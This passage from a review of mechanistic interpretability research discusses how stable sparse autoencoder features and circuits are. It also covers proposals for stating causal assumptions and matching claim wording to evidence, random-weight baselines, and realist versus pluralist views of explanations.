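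One paper argues that many unstable features come from a block whose internal directions are arbitrary. It tests this on artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lie in a single plane. Dictionaries trained on the data recovered the other 80 almost every time. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the plane itself was partly consistent across dictionaries.

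In GPT-2, the unstable features of one dictionary likewise span roughly the same region as those of another. But by the researchers' measure, this region has about 450 to 500 dimensions, around 60% of the state's 768, which is far too large to be the block of a single concept. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, explain the disagreement concept by concept. When a concept lies along a curve, as the days of the week do in some models, many sets of directions can describe the curve equally well. For example, suppose a day sits at (0.71, 0.71) on a circle of radius 1:

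| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Coefficients | 0.71 and 0.71 | 1 and 0 |
| State after removing the first feature | (0, 0.71) | (0, 0) |
| State after setting both coefficients for the day at (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Removing one feature leads to different states in the two models, and neither state is on the circle, but replacing the whole block gives the same day in both. Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting features in groups. They look for these groups by checking which features tend to occur together or exclude one another, but warn that this is unreliable because individual features often respond to a mixture of things.

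### Removing a feature and its closest match

All these comparisons concern what features look like. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) measures how much the choice of dictionary changes an intervention. The researchers built a steering vector, a direction to add to the state, from each of 15 dictionaries and tested how much of a lost signal it restored. All 15 restored more than a random direction, which restored 13.4%, but only two beat the plain difference between class averages, which restored 64.3%. Changing only the seed, with dictionary size and sparsity held fixed, shifted the result by up to 18.4 percentage points.

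Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested individual features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, separately removed its closest match from a dictionary with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

error = total squared difference between the two changes / total squared size of the first change

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A second change in the right direction but half the size would just pass. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings:

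| Setting | Pairs that passed | Strong matches | Strong matches that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 208 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 281 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 226 |

A strong match has a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the reading and writing directions, close to Paulo and Belrose's standard for a shared feature. Every pair that passed was a strong match, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% of strong matches failed. Two features can add the same direction to the state and still be active on different parts of an image. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a dictionary with random directions, so the passes were not accidental.

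Running the whole model for every pair is slow, so Li also compared what the two features add at the edited layer. This comparison correctly predicted the outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But in at least one case, the two features added nearly the same thing and had clearly different effects on the output, even on new images.

If the second dictionary had merely split a feature into several parts, a combination of its features should have reproduced the original effect. Li fitted weighted combinations of all the second dictionary's features, but this raised the number of passes only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures. However, Li always started from a single feature in the first dictionary, and in the circle example a single feature has no fixed meaning. A fairer test of the block explanation would replace a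 whole group of features in each dictionary and compare the effects.

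## What researchers propose an intervention claim should state

A claim such as "layer 20 of Llama stores the carry digit" leaves out which coordinates the researchers changed, what values they put there and what they assumed about the rest of the network. Several of the disputes described above were about these details, so some researchers have proposed rules for what a claim based on an intervention should state.

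### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a paper making a causal claim should list its *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the experiment supports that claim rather than another explanation. Economists already expect this of one another, and although it hasn't ended their disputes about cause and effect, it gives critics specific assumptions to test. Lin and Liu name three assumptions for patching: the patched components include every causal route, the patch doesn't activate a dormant route, and the score reflects the behaviour of interest. One assumption for DAS is that the search found a real alignment rather than an artefact of the optimizer.

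They audited ten papers, which they chose by hand from work on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One coder judged each paper:

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it test them? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a score, such as IIA, as causal support without stating assumptions separately? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

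A paper got a "yes" in the first row only if it had a section devoted to the assumptions. Both papers with a "no" in the last row study how interpretability methods fail. One is the paper by Makelov and colleagues on GPT-2 small.

A second audit, in which two coders reviewed 30 papers, also found no dedicated section. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not contain such a section, so this result adds almost nothing to the first. Either 19 or 26 papers relied on a score in place of assumptions, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

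The audit is probably right that papers in this field rarely list their assumptions, but researchers may still have examined assumptions they didn't list. Wang and colleagues looked for parallel routes in the IOI circuit, contrary to Lin and Liu's claim that they never engaged with the possibility. They reported that their own circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. A list of assumptions would have made this easier to find in the paper.

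Lin and Liu propose five rules:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. Number the assumptions in the main text, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what result would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if an assumption failed.

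They anticipate that authors might fill such a section with boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. The coders' low agreement suggests reviewers may find this hard. Lin and Liu instead conclude from it that current papers state their assumptions too vaguely for anyone to classify.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper whose title begins with the same word, start from a hierarchy of causal questions that Judea Pearl developed. They illustrate it with a model that refuses some requests:

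| Kind of question | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's state | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Changing the state changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change works on other prompts |

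Evidence for one row doesn't establish a claim in the next row. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the method behind each claim. The wording was too strong for the evidence by one level in 41.1% of claims and by two levels in 12.4%, or 53.5% in all. Most of the one-level gaps came from patching experiments after which researchers wrote that a component "encodes" something or called their result "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues stress that this measures how a reader might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

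The figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original judgements with human oversight. When seven models classified the same claims from a fixed set of instructions, the share they judged overstated ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus 4.5 gave 41.9%. Excusing conventional phrases lowers the original figure to 47.0%. Overstatement is evidently common, but we can't tell from these results whether it affects a third of claims or two thirds.

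The instructions classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, while the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors classifies "X encodes Y" as an association. Interchange interventions also count as interventional evidence in the instructions but as counterfactual evidence in the checklist. Suppose a researcher patches a subspace with DAS and writes that it encodes the carry. That wording is one level stronger than the evidence supports under the instructions, but two levels weaker under the checklist.

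Under Geiger and colleagues' more exact definition, a part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can sometimes misrepresent the property. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small meets the first condition, because it separates the two name orders, but there is little sign that the model uses it on ordinary sentences. Writing "carries information about" for the first condition and "uses" for the second would avoid most of the ambiguity in "encodes".

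Counterfactual questions are also easier to answer for a network than for a patient. A doctor can't both give and withhold a drug from one patient at once, but an experimenter can rerun a network on the same prompt with a single state changed. If the network is deterministic and its input is the only outside influence, the rerun gives the counterfactual answer for that prompt. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching a transformer counts as answering a counterfactual question. Their instructions also place proofs of uniqueness at the counterfactual level, and a single rerun can't prove uniqueness. In the three-unit network, we can calculate every counterfactual exactly and still find several directions that pass.

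### One claim written out

Consider the sentence "GPT-2 small stores the order of the names in a direction in its residual stream", a fair short summary of one result from Makelov and colleagues. With the site, interventions and assumptions written out, it might read:

> In IOI sentences, GPT-2 small carries the order of the two opening names along one learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token. Copying the state along this direction from a sentence with the opposite order made the model give the wrong name, as intended, in 74.8% of tests on a new template. This result supports the claim only if the patch works through a signal that the model also uses on ordinary sentences. Finding that patching the whole state at the same site had little effect would count against this assumption. The tests do not rule out that other directions would also work, or show that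 this one works for other kinds of sentence.

Patching the whole state had a large effect, so the claim passes the test stated in it. A claim about the MLP direction in the same layer could sound equally confident only if it were short enough to leave out the test results. That direction seldom changed the answer, and patching the whole MLP state had no comparable effect.

Even when a claim names its test, the test may be too weak. All four directions in the three-unit network would pass this one. A careful author would also compare effect sizes, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend, and, for a claim about two components, run the joint patch that Kadu and colleagues used.

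### Resampling the data and changing the settings

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and propose reporting how much it would vary. They ran several versions of attribution patching on GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter Llama models. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year than the one given.

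They compared circuits by *overlap*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Some circuits came from resampled data, made by drawing examples at random from the original set, so that some appeared twice and others not at all. Other circuits came from new datasets of the same kind or from paraphrased prompts.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
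|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, reusing the same examples gave less stable circuits than using new or reworded ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections are sensitive to sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more stable when the prompts change. But the rows may not be directly comparable, because they didn't paraphrase the subject-verb task, on which the circuits' outputs in one Llama model differed from the full model's about 75% of the time.

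The effects of individual connections vary across inputs even before researchers select a circuit. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection often varied by about half its average size, and gradient estimates of the effect often varied by more than the average.

Changing the settings had even larger effects. On the date task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections out of 35. Each circuit disagreed with the model on about 20% of inputs, so these are two moderately good explanations with little in common. On IOI, circuits of six and nine connections shared just one, for an overlap of 0.071. But both disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so both searches failed and their low overlap is weak evidence of rival explanations.

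Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average of 0.561 is below that. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. When they corrupted GPT-2's inputs with different amounts of noise, the method selected different circuits.

As they point out, instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, since more data or better estimates might remove some of it. Stability doesn't prove that a circuit is unique either. In the tiny model that joins two identical copies with OR, a search that always tries to delete the same copy first will always keep the other. The circuits it finds would have an overlap of 1, even though trying to delete the other copy first would give a different circuit.

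### Networks with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for testing many locations at once. The interpretability paper proposes a similar check for neural networks, which is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. The p-value is then

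p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

The experiments used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The trained network must beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

The researchers first trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. For the location of named places in Pythia-160M, the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which already predicted location better than guessing. The trained model clearly beat this stricter baseline by its final layers.

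These tests concern probes, but earlier experiments show why patching also needs comparison with a random baseline. Untrained language models passed the IOI test when non-linear maps were used, and a random MLP contained a stronger direction than the real MLP did.

A comparison with random networks would probably miss other errors. The map that made gender appear to control verb number relied on features the trained model had learned. Random networks lack those features, so the trained model might well score higher, and the false claim would then pass. The paper calls this kind of check a very low bar.

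### Does the mechanism have to be unique?

Researchers who follow all these rules may still find several explanations that fit, and they disagree about whether that is a problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model for answering chosen questions about a network. The researcher decides which questions matter and how often, what kinds of explanation to allow, and how to score a wrong answer. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error.

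In the OR model with copies A and B, suppose 90% of the questions people intend to ask concern ordinary inputs, 5% concern setting A to 1 while the input is 0, and 5% concern doing the same to B. The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are each wrong 5% of the time, and the circuit with both is never wrong. If all the questions concern ordinary inputs, the three circuits give the same answers, so a pragmatist can use whichever is most convenient.

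Different uses may also need different degrees of uniqueness. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right block of coordinates, while editing a fact requires the individual coordinates.

The weakness of this view is that people seldom know all their questions in advance. In the two-coordinate example for the carry, d separates the sums and s changes the answer. The patch worked because d was 1 or −1 on the tested sums, which was enough to move s past −5. If d is only 0.5 or −0.5 on some new sums, the same patch moves s only to −4, and the answer doesn't change. The model still adds these sums correctly, but patching the site no longer controls the answer, and the original tests gave no evidence that this would happen.

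Nanda and others proposed in 2025 that interpretability be judged by success on well-chosen test tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out internal explanations that would pass it but fail elsewhere. A pragmatist can add the new inputs to the list of questions, but someone who knew that d and s were unrelated would have known to test smaller values of d before relying on the site.

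In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the realist position that neural networks contain explanations researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. An example from Joshi and colleagues helps show the view's appeal, though they don't use it to defend realism. Two iron filings look and weigh the same, but one is magnetized, and only a magnet reveals the difference. On a realist reading, the filings differed before anyone had a magnet, and two networks that pass the same tests may differ in the same way.

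A well-defined measure of fit may still give several explanations the same score. For example, the two descriptions of the three-unit network have no hidden difference that a better measurement could detect.

The algorithm that fits a network best can also be the wrong one to choose. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a simple algorithm for comparing objects except on one pair, which it wrongly treats as the same. An algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm fits less well, but it lets us say that the network mistook two different objects for a match, and it may better predict what the network would do on other inputs.

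Geiger and colleagues accept that one system can have several true descriptions. For example, a programmer can correctly describe the same training run as gradient descent, as the Adam algorithm, or as Adam with a particular learning rate. These descriptions differ in their level of detail, and each is useful for a different purpose. The two descriptions of the three-unit network differ instead in how they divide it into variables. If both give the same results for every intervention, then on this pluralist view it is a mistake to ask which is the real one.

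Pluralism is harder to apply when the descriptions don't obviously agree. If every translation between descriptions is allowed, even an untrained network can be truly described as almost any algorithm. Two accounts may also look like different views of one mechanism when one of them is wrong. For example, the OR and AND readings of a unit in the XOR network may both seem valid, but a patch could distinguish them.

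Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but couldn't be compared because their methods were inconsistent. A pluralist can't count the two conclusions as true descriptions until someone has stated both in terms of the same sites and interventions and checked whether their predictions agree.
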